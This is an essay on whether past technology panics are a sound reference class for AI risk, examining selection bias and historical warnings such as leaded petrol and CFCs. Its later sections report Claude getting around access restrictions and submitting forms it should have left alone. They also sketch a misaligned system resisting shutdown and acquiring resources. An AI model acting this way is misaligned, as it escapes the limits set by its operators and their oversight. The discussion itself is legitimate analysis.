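# Why past technology panics may be a poor reference class for AI risk

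## The argument from past panics, and how its lists are made

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence warn that it could cause a catastrophe, and a number of them say it could cause human extinction. A common reply is that people also feared trains, electricity, novels and recorded music, and the disasters they predicted never came, so the present fear will probably come to nothing too. Investors, policy analysts, columnists and scientists have all made this argument, and have continued to make it as the fear has spread. In *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, the columnist Hammer (2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity", and treated the figure as a symptom of a panic that politicians and AI executives were encouraging.

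### Who makes the charge

Probably the best-known statement of the argument is *Why AI Will Save the World*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a "social contagion" of belief that it will destroy the world, or society, or both. He granted in the same passage that many technologies have had bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. But he complained that panic inflates a concern, possibly a legitimate one, until people find the serious part of it harder to confront. He also argued that software has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, pointed out that Andreessen has money at stake, since AI is core to many of the startups he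 invests in. Andreessen in turn accused safety researchers of being "paid to be doomers", though neither charge shows whether the warnings are true.

Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, made the argument briefly at a DealBook Summit roundtable, saying that people had at some point thought "everything from trains to electricity" would be the end of the world. Evidence that anyone expected this of either is hard to find.

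In May 2023, Grady and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, published *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, which described a "Tech Panic Cycle" with four stages. In Trusting Beginnings, few people know the technology and fear is low, until alarmists notice it. In Rising Panic, threatened industries, journalists and politicians repeat and amplify the fears. In Deflating Fears, the public starts using the technology and learns what it is like. In Moving On, the old fears have become a joke and the alarmists have turned to something newer. Grady and Castro traced the cycle through printed books, recorded sound and film. Their examples from the press include two fourteen-year-olds who left home in 1884 after reading dime novels, headlines that blamed jazz for murder and suicide, and a Heidelberg physician who blamed it for tooth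 decay. They placed generative AI (software that produces text, images or music on request) in the second stage, and advised lawmakers to wait until the fourth before making any new rules aimed at it.

Andreessen's evidence was the Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter that reprints old newspaper alarms about bicycles, radio, the Walkman and much else. It was still drawing comparisons with AI in June 2026, when it likened the alarm over Anthropic's model Mythos to a 1990s scare about SATAN, a program that finds software vulnerabilities. A guest essay in the newsletter, McKenzie (2023), *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?*, compared Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone, with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* forecast mass famine. World population has since grown from three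 and a half billion to more than eight billion, and the famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen. McKenzie also recalled that governments that believed in overpopulation introduced forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. Such harm from false alarms, which rarely falls on the people who raise them, is a serious part of the case.

The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, listed failed forecasts of catastrophe and left out bicycles and jazz. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would destroy European civilization. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, an eminent scholar of international relations, said that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it.

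### The argument in three steps

A moral panic is public alarm that is out of proportion to its object, which people cast as a threat to society's values. For example, after a boy on an electric scooter knocks over a shopper, a town might demand a curfew for all teenagers on the grounds that they no longer respect anything. The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the term in a 1972 book about the British reaction to mods and rockers, two youth groups who had caused disturbances at seaside resorts. In Cohen's account, which Garland (2008) quotes at length in *On the concept of moral panic*, a condition or group of people comes to be seen as "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians oppose it, experts offer solutions, and then the matter fades or gets worse. In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda reduced the idea to five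 criteria: concern about some conduct; hostility toward the people responsible; a broad consensus that the threat is real; disproportion between the alarm and the harm; and volatility, meaning that the alarm rises suddenly and can fade just as fast.

Calling something a moral panic implies that concern is out of proportion to the danger, which is hard to judge when the danger still lies ahead. Some critics say that nobody can measure disproportion even for past scares, but Goode replied that the concept "has substance and can be measured". He may well be right about past scares, since one can compare the volume of newspaper coverage with the number of injuries. For a catastrophe that has not happened, the analyst must first estimate how likely it is, and that estimate is what people dispute. Garland adds that the problem behind a moral panic may turn out to be "serious, trivial, or a figment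 of the imagination", and treats street robbery and firearm murders as far from innocuous. Even if public concern about AI is hysteria, the danger could still be real.

The rest of the argument is statistical, and a fire alarm in a block of flats can illustrate its terms. The *reference class* is the set of past cases used for comparison with a new one, here the building's earlier alarms. The *base rate* is the share of those cases that turned out a given way. If burnt toast set off 19 of the last 20 alarms, the base rate for burnt toast is 19 in 20. A tenant who stays in bed because of that figure takes the *outside view*, judging the case by how similar cases turned out. A tenant who opens the door and sniffs for smoke takes the *inside view*, judging the case by its own details and causes.

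The argument from past panics then goes as follows:

1. Past alarms about new technologies were nearly all wrong.
2. The fear of AI is an alarm of that kind.
3. So the fear of AI is probably wrong too.

The first step requires collecting past warnings by a rule that ignores how they turned out, then scoring each one. The second requires evidence that the fear of AI shares whatever made the earlier alarms fail; newspaper coverage of both is not enough. The conclusion follows only if nothing known about AI in particular is strong enough to move the estimate away from the base rate, as the smell of smoke would for a tenant who had heard twenty false alarms.

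If Andreessen is right that every technology that matters has set off a panic, then harmful technologies have done so as well as harmless ones, and a panic about AI gives no clue as to which kind it is. Anyone who accepts his premise should therefore ignore the public mood and examine the technology, as he comes close to conceding.

### How compilers choose their cases

The usual evidence for the first step is a list of past panics, gathered to show that fears about new technologies are usually wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on how the compiler chose the entries. Pessimists Archive displays an endorsement from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who praised the site for documenting "the alarm over many beneficial innovations, such as electricity, bicycles, elevators, radio". Selecting beneficial innovations biases the list, because people can judge an innovation beneficial only after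 seeing its results, and by then almost all the alarms about it will have proved wrong. Compilers also like clippings that make modern readers laugh, which tends to exclude warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, asked in the margin whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive.

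Statisticians call this problem selection bias, which is error that arises when the way someone picked the cases is linked to how the cases turned out. Suppose that over a century newspapers print 40 warnings about new technologies, of which 20 come true and 20 are false alarms. An editor then searches the old papers for fears that seem absurd today. Twelve of the false alarms seem absurd and none of the true warnings do, so all 12 entries on the editor's list are false alarms, although only half of the original warnings were.

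If 36 of the 40 warnings had come true, the editor would have found fewer clippings, perhaps two or three, but all of them would still have been false alarms. In general, let *p* be the share of all warnings that were false, *f* the chance that a false warning gets onto the list, and *t* the chance that a true one does. The share of false alarms on the list is then *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*t*). When *t* is zero, this share is 100% for any *p* above zero, so we can't infer the real rate from the percentage on the list. Including an occasional true warning changes the percentage only slightly. If one of the 20 true warnings gets onto the list, false alarms still make up 12 of 13 entries, or 92%.

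This leaves open what share of past warnings were right. To find out, researchers would have to collect warnings without regard to how they turned out, as the sociologist Allan Mazur attempted for health scares. The lists do refute the claim that earlier generations took new technology calmly. Grady and Castro note, for example, that the technology critic Tristan Harris said nobody got upset about bicycles, when newspapers had accused bicycles of driving people insane.

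The Tech Panic Cycle has selection built into it. Grady and Castro open their account of its last stage with "The tech apocalypse never arrives", so a technology whose dangers proved real would not complete the cycle and could never serve as an example of it. Their advice to lawmakers has the same weakness, because a government in the middle of Rising Panic cannot tell whether the last stage is coming.

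Lists also count small and large worries equally, so tooth decay from jazz and mass famine each get one entry. If eleven fears about manners and morals prove unfounded, that is poor evidence about a twelfth fear, of mass death. The number of entries is arbitrary too. Grady and Castro quote four 1920s headlines that blame jazz for delinquency, suicide, murder and bodily ailments, which could count as four false alarms or one.

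Mueller's list escapes the objection about size, but he too chose forecasts that he knew had failed, and one of them was partly right. The next war did come and killed tens of millions of people, though armies hardly used gas in it and European civilization survived. *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, cites a much longer list, Wikipedia's catalogue of more than 200 predictions of apocalypse, most of them religious. Lists of such predictions have a further bias, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. The blog post *we live in the luckiest timeline* applies this thought to the Cold War and COVID and concludes that survival offers "basically zero insight" into the probability of existential risks. A commenter objected that none of these dangers would have ended humanity, so there would have been people to keep the record either way. That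 seems right about COVID and more debatable about nuclear war. But for a danger that would leave no survivors, people would only ever see failed predictions.

People who fear AI also compile lists. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite leaded petrol and Chornobyl as catastrophic risks that people minimised. The Guardian's reviewer answered with Malthus's population apocalypse and Y2K, the computer failure that many expected in January 2000 (passage reposted in Currier, 2025, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*). Both kinds of list select warnings by how they turned out, so setting one against the other does not produce a base rate.

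### Predictions that partly came true

Sorting warnings into true and false is harder than either kind of list suggests. In an October 2025 essay called *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger algon33 checked whether some predictions that people now mock had come true. (The essay was partly prompted by the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of fears of AI to fears of coffee, which Scott Alexander had already criticised in an essay.) Socrates argued that books would harm memory, and educated people no longer recite epic poems at will. Critics of the textile machines said the machines would put workers out of their jobs, and they did. People warned that coffee shops would threaten the social order, and revolutionaries did meet in them.

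algon33 gives no sources, and the claims vary in strength. The displacement of textile workers is a commonplace of economic history; the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works would need evidence that the essay lacks. algon33 also concedes that the critics got many details wrong and expected more ruin than came.

Still, the same prediction can count as right or wrong depending on who assesses it. The composer John Philip Sousa warned that with recorded music "singing will no longer be a fine accomplishment". Grady and Castro list this among overblown concerns. algon33, without mentioning Sousa, lists singing together for entertainment among the things people have given up. Such a warning combines a forecast of what will change with a judgement of how bad the change will be. The mocked critics often did tolerably well on the forecast. Later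 generations rejected the judgement, but they had grown up with the technology and had different values.

Defenders of the comparison can fairly answer that people adapted and ended up better off. Grady and Castro accept that many past concerns were legitimate and that a harm which never came may still have been a real risk, but they argue that "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks". Their example of the American musicians' union supports this. Worried about its members' livelihoods, the union banned them from making recordings in 1942, and later agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties. On employment, Wladawsky-Berger (2023) allowed that concerns about AI may be unique, but thought the likely shift in the labour force comparable to the earlier moves out of agriculture and manufacturing. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the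 libertarian Cato Institute, concludes more generally that technology makes lives better. Even algon33 thinks that books, looms and coffee shops were worth it on net.

This argument is better than the one from failed predictions, but it replaces "past alarms were nearly all wrong" with something like "past harms were nearly all bearable, and justified by the benefits". Weavers who lost their living bore more of the harm than the people who later bought cheap cloth. Adaptation also requires time and survivors. Musicians and record companies could fight over royalties for years because both were still there to bargain. The argument therefore works much better for lost jobs, lost skills and changed habits than for extinction, the subject of the gravest warnings about AI.

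## How often past warnings proved right

The best available count of true and false warnings concerns health scares. In the 1970s a team led by the researcher Edward Lawless found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public, and studied 45 of them in detail. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur checked 31 of Lawless's cases, all of them health alarms from 1948 to 1971, against what scientists had since learned. They included alarms about fluoridated water, DDT, the sweetener cyclamate, nuclear weapons tests and the contraceptive pill. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid.

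Mazur also looked for signs that newspaper readers could have used at the time to judge a warning. Warnings that reached the press as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. The journalist J.W. Anderson reported in Resources, the magazine of the institute that published the book, that warnings journalists or sources had pushed hard were no more or less likely to be valid than those with routine coverage. The volume of alarm was therefore no evidence either way in Mazur's cases, although people who call the fear of AI a panic often treat it as a reason for doubt.

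Warnings were also more likely to be true when they appeared on their own than amid other scares. But these signs are only rough guides. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT proved right, although she wrote as a journalist and citizen and *Silent Spring* came out soon after two other scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

Eighteen out of 31 is 58%, but that figure is uncertain. Lawless meant his 45 cases to be representative but followed no strict criteria in choosing them. He left out workplace hazards, where asbestos and lead did much of their early damage, so the sample may contain too few true warnings. He may also have passed over the silliest scares in looking for cases worth detailed study, which would bias the sample the other way. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41%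 to 74%. All the cases concern health, so they reveal little about other kinds of fear. Still, they contradict the claim that past alarms were nearly all wrong, at least for health alarms that made the news.

### Eighty-eight supposed overreactions

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined how often governments had acted against dangers that did not exist. Their chapter appeared in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of a series on hazards that authorities had been slow to control. For the first volume, the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. They then compared each case with reviews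 by bodies such as the World Health Organization.

They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the risk was not there. Four cases passed:

- the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu
- the cancer warning on saccharin
- American restrictions on irradiated food
- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned

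Of the other 84 cases, they judged 28 to be real risks and 32 to be undecided. In 11, no government had regulated anything. In 7, the critics had considered only part of the danger, and the remaining 6 were trade-offs between risks.

Hansen and Tickner's four cases leave out some false alarms. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, and large studies then found no link. Most people would call that a false alarm, and a harmful one. But because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine throughout, Hansen and Tickner put the case under "unregulated alarms", along with the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. Adding all 11 cases in that category to the four would count too many, because the 11 also include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured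 many women before its maker stopped selling it in 1974.

If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false positives could rise from 4 to 36. The evidence on some of them already points that way. Hansen and Tickner left mobile phones undecided, but a 2024 review by Ken Karipidis and colleagues, commissioned by the World Health Organization, found no link between the phones and brain cancer.

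The "real risks" are also open to dispute. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox sharply criticised an earlier version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he objected that its criteria could label a risk real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a true value, or a statistical association as a cause. The final list counts monosodium glutamate, a common food flavouring, as a real risk, which would surprise many toxicologists. The two counts also overlap, since Mazur's book was one of Hansen and Tickner's main sources, but they sometimes disagree. For example, the cranberry scare is a false alarm in Anderson's account of Mazur but undecided in Hansen and Tickner's study.

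Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between". Their method cannot establish that, because they did not count all the precautionary measures governments had taken. But their work does cast doubt on the critics' lists, because even if Cox is right about half of the 28 real risks, about one in six of the supposed overreactions concerned something dangerous.

### Five warnings that proved right

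Most of the case histories in the European Environment Agency's volumes are correct warnings that were missed, so they have the opposite selection bias from a collection of absurd clippings. The five cases below share this bias, so they cannot show how often warnings proved right, but they do show what a correct warning looked like before anyone could be sure it was correct.

| Danger | Who warned, and when | Evidence at the time | Reply | What settled it |
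|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Lucy Deane, British factory inspector, 1898 | Sharp dust particles under a microscope; sick workers | No specific controls for three decades | A 1930 government survey found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the workers examined |
| Leaded petrol | William Mansfield Clark, chemist, 1922; Yandell Henderson, physiologist, 1925 | Lead's known toxicity; deaths of workers | No proof of harm to the public; no alternative | Measurements of pollution and studies of children, 1960s and 1970s |
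| Nuclear weapons | Leo Szilard, physicist, 1930s; the Franck Report, 1945 | Theory, then laboratory physics | A remote possibility; later, a long American monopoly | The 1945 bombs; the 1949 Soviet test |
| Tobacco | Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the US, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, 1950 | Comparisons of lung-cancer patients with other people | Cigarette companies said there was no proof | Long-term studies; the US Surgeon General's report of 1964 |
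| CFCs (gases in spray cans and refrigerators) | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists, 1974 | Laboratory chemistry and calculation | Manufacturers called the theory unproven | The Antarctic ozone hole, reported in 1985 |

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's laboratory at General Motors discovered that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which the fuel ignites too early. Clark, who knew the compound had been studied during the war as a possible weapon, warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. When the Service enquired, Midgley replied that the company had given the matter "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

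In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate. Five died within about a week, and others died at DuPont and General Motors plants. Kovarik (2005) recounts in *ETHYL* that a supervisor blamed the men's insanity on overwork and that Thomas Midgley, who had helped develop the additive, poured it over his own hands in front of reporters. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. The US Bureau of Mines then published animal tests, paid for by General Motors, that found little danger to the public. Critics complained that the bureau had used too few animals, for too short a time, in well-ventilated cages.

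The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in Washington for 20 May 1925. Earlier that month, The World's *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925) reported Midgley as saying that the defence would rest largely on field experience, meaning huge sales and no reported ill effects. The doctors answered that lead poisoning builds up slowly. Henderson predicted that it would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, pointed out that a company might control conditions inside a factory but nobody could control the whole country. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether industry should give it up because some animals had died.

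A committee of experts then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but cautioned that longer exposure might lead to chronic disease. It said the investigation had to continue, but it lapsed, and the industry paid for the research on the additive for the next forty years.

Some of the evidence that ended the use of leaded petrol came from outside medicine. Clair Patterson, a geochemist trying to work out the age of the Earth, kept finding stray lead in his samples. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about a thousand times the natural amount of lead. Later studies found that lead damaged children's brains at levels doctors had considered safe, and the United States had taken most leaded petrol off the market by 1986. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping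 of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that the fuel lowered the IQ of the living American population by a total of roughly 824 million points, or two or three points a person.

Henderson was not right about everything. He had also told newspapers that a single faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among passers-by, a claim that would fit in a list of absurd fears. But he was right on the main point, and Midgley was wrong. Midgley had relied on a two-year track record, but the harm took decades to show.

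### The atomic bomb

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. If an atom that absorbs one neutron gives off two, those can set off two more atoms, then four, then eight. After about 80 doublings, which can take a few millionths of a second, the reaction involves some 10²⁴ atoms, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had just dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard did not know which element would work, if any, but he patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

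Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and within months Szilard and others found that this released spare neutrons. By Szilard's later account, Enrico Fermi still thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Another physicist, Isidor Rabi, replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. In August 1939 Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany might be interested in uranium. The warning about the bomb came true six years later. Germany never came close to building one, but the fear that it would helped persuade the United States to build its own.

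In June 1945 Szilard and six colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck. They argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi, saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The Franck Report also forecast that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years. It tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Franck Report was less accurate in forecasting that other countries would draw level in eight to ten years, since the Soviet arsenal did not match the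 American one in numbers until the late 1970s. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads.

The atomic bomb was built, and an arms race followed. But no nuclear war has ended civilization, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That may be because the danger was always smaller than people feared, because deterrence and arms control reduced it, or because several crises happened to end well. Historians still disagree about how much each of these mattered, and a tally that counts "nuclear weapons" as a single true or false warning leaves out that uncertainty.

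### When a warning removes its own evidence

Some warnings lead people to remove the danger, so the predicted harm never happens. Such a warning can later look just like a false alarm, especially to people too young to remember the fix.

The ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, is the clearest case. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine. Molina and Rowland worked out what would happen next:

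Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom from a CFC can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because it emerges from the reactions unchanged. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and after the discovery of the ozone hole, governments agreed to worldwide cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Paul Newman and colleagues later simulated a world without those controls and found that two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065. A 1994 book by Joseph Bast and colleagues had treated concern about ozone depletion as an overreaction, so Hansen and Tickner included it among the 88 supposed overreactions they collected, but they judged the risk to be real.

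Anyone whose prediction has failed can say that people heeded it. One way to check is to look at places that did nothing. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It reached about 40 million people before reports of a rare nerve disease among the vaccinated stopped the campaign. No epidemic followed, but the vaccine was not the reason, because swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter, including in countries that had not vaccinated against it. Hansen and Tickner count the case as a false positive, though they add that the decision was not obviously wrong given what scientists knew.

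It is harder to tell whether the warnings about Y2K were right. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent, by common estimates, at least $300 billion on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. The software engineer Martyn Thomas has argued that the repairs prevented a great deal of damage, and faults that slipped through show that the bug was real. For example, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had prepared very little also had few problems, which suggests that fixing many systems after they failed would have been cheaper. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries relied less on old software and received corrected versions from suppliers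 elsewhere. This can't be tested, but probably the repairs averted many real failures and the predictions of general collapse were exaggerated.

Any count that scores warnings by whether disaster followed will record a warning as a false alarm if people heeded it and prevented the disaster. Mazur, like Hansen and Tickner, largely avoided this by asking whether the hazard was real. Toxicologists can often establish that even after a substance is banned, but it is much harder to establish whether a war that did not break out was a real danger.

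### Were these ever panics?

Defenders of the comparison with past panics can object that these five examples belong to a different class from fears of bicycles and jazz. Asbestos, tobacco and the rest did physical harm that scientists could measure, and most people underestimated it at first, whereas in a panic people overestimate the harm.

The objection that these warnings were not seen as panics is largely right for asbestos and tobacco. People usually replied to those warnings that proof was missing, and few thought the public hysterical. The objection fits leaded petrol badly, because the warning did look like a panic to the people selling the fuel. The Bayway deaths were front-page news, and bans followed quickly. A New York Times editorial contrasted the "scientific" view, that production should continue, with the "sentimental" one. In an oral history that Kovarik quotes, Howard recalled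 Midgley's point that everyone is exposed to some lead anyway, and said that it had seemed to provide "an answer to the hysteria".

The objection may be circular in the same way as the Tech Panic Cycle. If only overblown alarms count as panics, nobody can tell whether a new alarm is a panic until they see how it turns out.

Some of the five warnings came before anyone had measured harm. Molina and Rowland published eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years before the discovery of fission. Both warnings rested on a specific mechanism that other scientists could test. The five cases show that even eminent people can be wrong to dismiss a warning. They do not show that a speculative warning is true, and even a warning with a plausible mechanism can be wrong. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so regulators had good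 reason to worry, but the process responsible does not appear to operate in people.

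## Whether fear of AI is the same kind of fear

The argument's second step is that the fear of AI is the same kind of fear as the earlier ones. Most of the famous past panics were about media and the young. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) cites, for example, a 1941 study in which the American paediatrician Mary Preston examined hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Critics had said much the same of novels in the eighteenth century, and later said it of comics, television, video games and social media.

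Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages. The public becomes afraid of a new technology. Politicians win attention by sharing the concern, then pass the question to scientists. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they have an answer, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead. In Orben's account, evidence seldom settled these fears, so a fear can fade without anyone disproving it. Experience of the technology also seems to calm people. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 psychology paper, found that people with personal experience of a new technology are less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young.

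Some fears about AI fit this pattern well, such as the worry that chatbots will make teenagers lonely or do their thinking for them. Warnings of catastrophe concern agentive technology, which pursues goals and chooses actions itself, whereas a comic book does nothing until somebody reads it. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding results, and they cannot fully check what aims the systems acquire. If a very capable system had aims that conflicted with human interests, it would have reason to prevent people from shutting it down and to gain money, computers and influence, because these help with almost any aim. People who give these warnings think humans could lose control permanently and might all die.

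People who reject the comparison with past panics claim three differences: AI would cause the harm through its own actions, the harm would be extinction or a permanent loss of control, and many of the people warning about it are building the technology.

### Trains, electricity and a particle collider

Railways frightened people. Nineteenth-century doctors used the term siderodromophobia for ailments they blamed on trains, and Bauer (1995), in *Technophobia*, mentions a "delirium furiosum" supposedly brought on by the mere sight of a passing locomotive. Some doctors thought the speed and jolting injured the brain, and that passengers who seemed well might suddenly turn violent. Electricity was a real danger. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a New York street in front of a crowd, and New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury their cables.

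These were fears of injury and madness, and no doctor or engineer seems to have described how either technology could wipe out humanity. Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer who is sceptical of warnings about AI, reached a similar conclusion in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026). He found no widespread fear that technology would end civilization until after the First World War. The closest earlier example was the "coal question", a worry among Victorian intellectuals that industry would run out of fuel, which the public mostly ignored.

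Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause human extinction. In 2008 a lawsuit in Hawaii tried to stop it from starting, on the grounds that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Hardly any physicists agreed. CERN, which runs the collider, answered that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without harm. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb had a similar fear in 1942, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues did the calculations and concluded that it would not.

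In both cases experts could largely settle the question with known physics. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI, and the experts disagree. This makes the fear of AI different from the fear of the collider, but the disagreement is not evidence that the danger is real, since experts can disagree for years about something harmless.

### Moral panics and disputes about risk

In 2001 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar distinguished moral panics from public disputes about technical risks, such as those over nuclear power. *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) sets out the differences. In a moral panic, powerful people, backed by the authority of experts, single out a "folk devil", a stigmatised group such as the mods. In a dispute about risk, institutions blame one another, the alarm tends to start with campaigners and the general public, and experts disagree. Ungar also thought that the test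 of whether alarm is out of proportion to the harm does not apply to risks in the same way, because the harm is still in the future.

On most of these points, the fear of an AI catastrophe looks like a dispute about risk. According to *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008), the moral panics that sociologists study are mainly about AIDS, child abuse, drugs, immigration, media violence, street crime and youth deviance. None of these involves a machine that might act by itself. The fear of AI also has no obvious folk devil, since people blame AI companies, the governments that fail to regulate them, or rival countries that make slowing down seem too risky. But many of the best-known warnings have come from eminent scientists and company heads, which is more like a moral panic in Ungar's scheme.

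Cavanagh doubts that the two kinds of alarm can be separated. In British press coverage of the internet between 1995 and 2000, the paedophile in the chatroom was a clear folk devil, yet newspapers also blamed internet companies and the state. AI could easily attract both kinds of alarm. Ungar's distinction is also about how people argue, so it doesn't show whether a danger exists. The dispute over mobile phones, for example, had no folk devil, and the phones are probably harmless.

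### Software that acts

Andreessen rejects the first claimed difference. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and he calls the idea that it might decide to kill humanity a category error. A sceptic could add that people feared disobedient creations long before they had computers. Bauer mentions the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, among the myths that historians have read as early fears of technology, and in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* the robots rise up against humanity. Fear of AI may well owe something to these stories, but a fear that starts in fiction can later acquire a real object. Whether this one has depends on what present systems do.

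Owning an AI model does not guarantee control over it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, acted in ways the company had not intended on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases Claude worked around an access restriction, and in others it submitted a form it should have left alone. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

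These cases count against Andreessen's position, because a toaster does not look for another way in when it meets an obstacle. But they do not show that Claude had lasting aims of its own or meant anyone harm. A system that gets around a restriction to finish its assigned task is still doing that task, and a critic could blame most of the incidents on poor engineering. To cause the kind of catastrophe people fear, a system would need aims that persist across tasks and conflict with human interests, and it would have to overcome people's attempts to stop it.

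METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures one part of that ability, which it calls the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper estimates that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, double about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

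The models did worse on work that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the tests useful.

A system that can finish three days' worth of a programmer's work is more than a passive medium like radio. But time horizons measure a system's competence, not its aims, and succeeding at half of a set of software tasks takes far less ability than overpowering people who are resisting.

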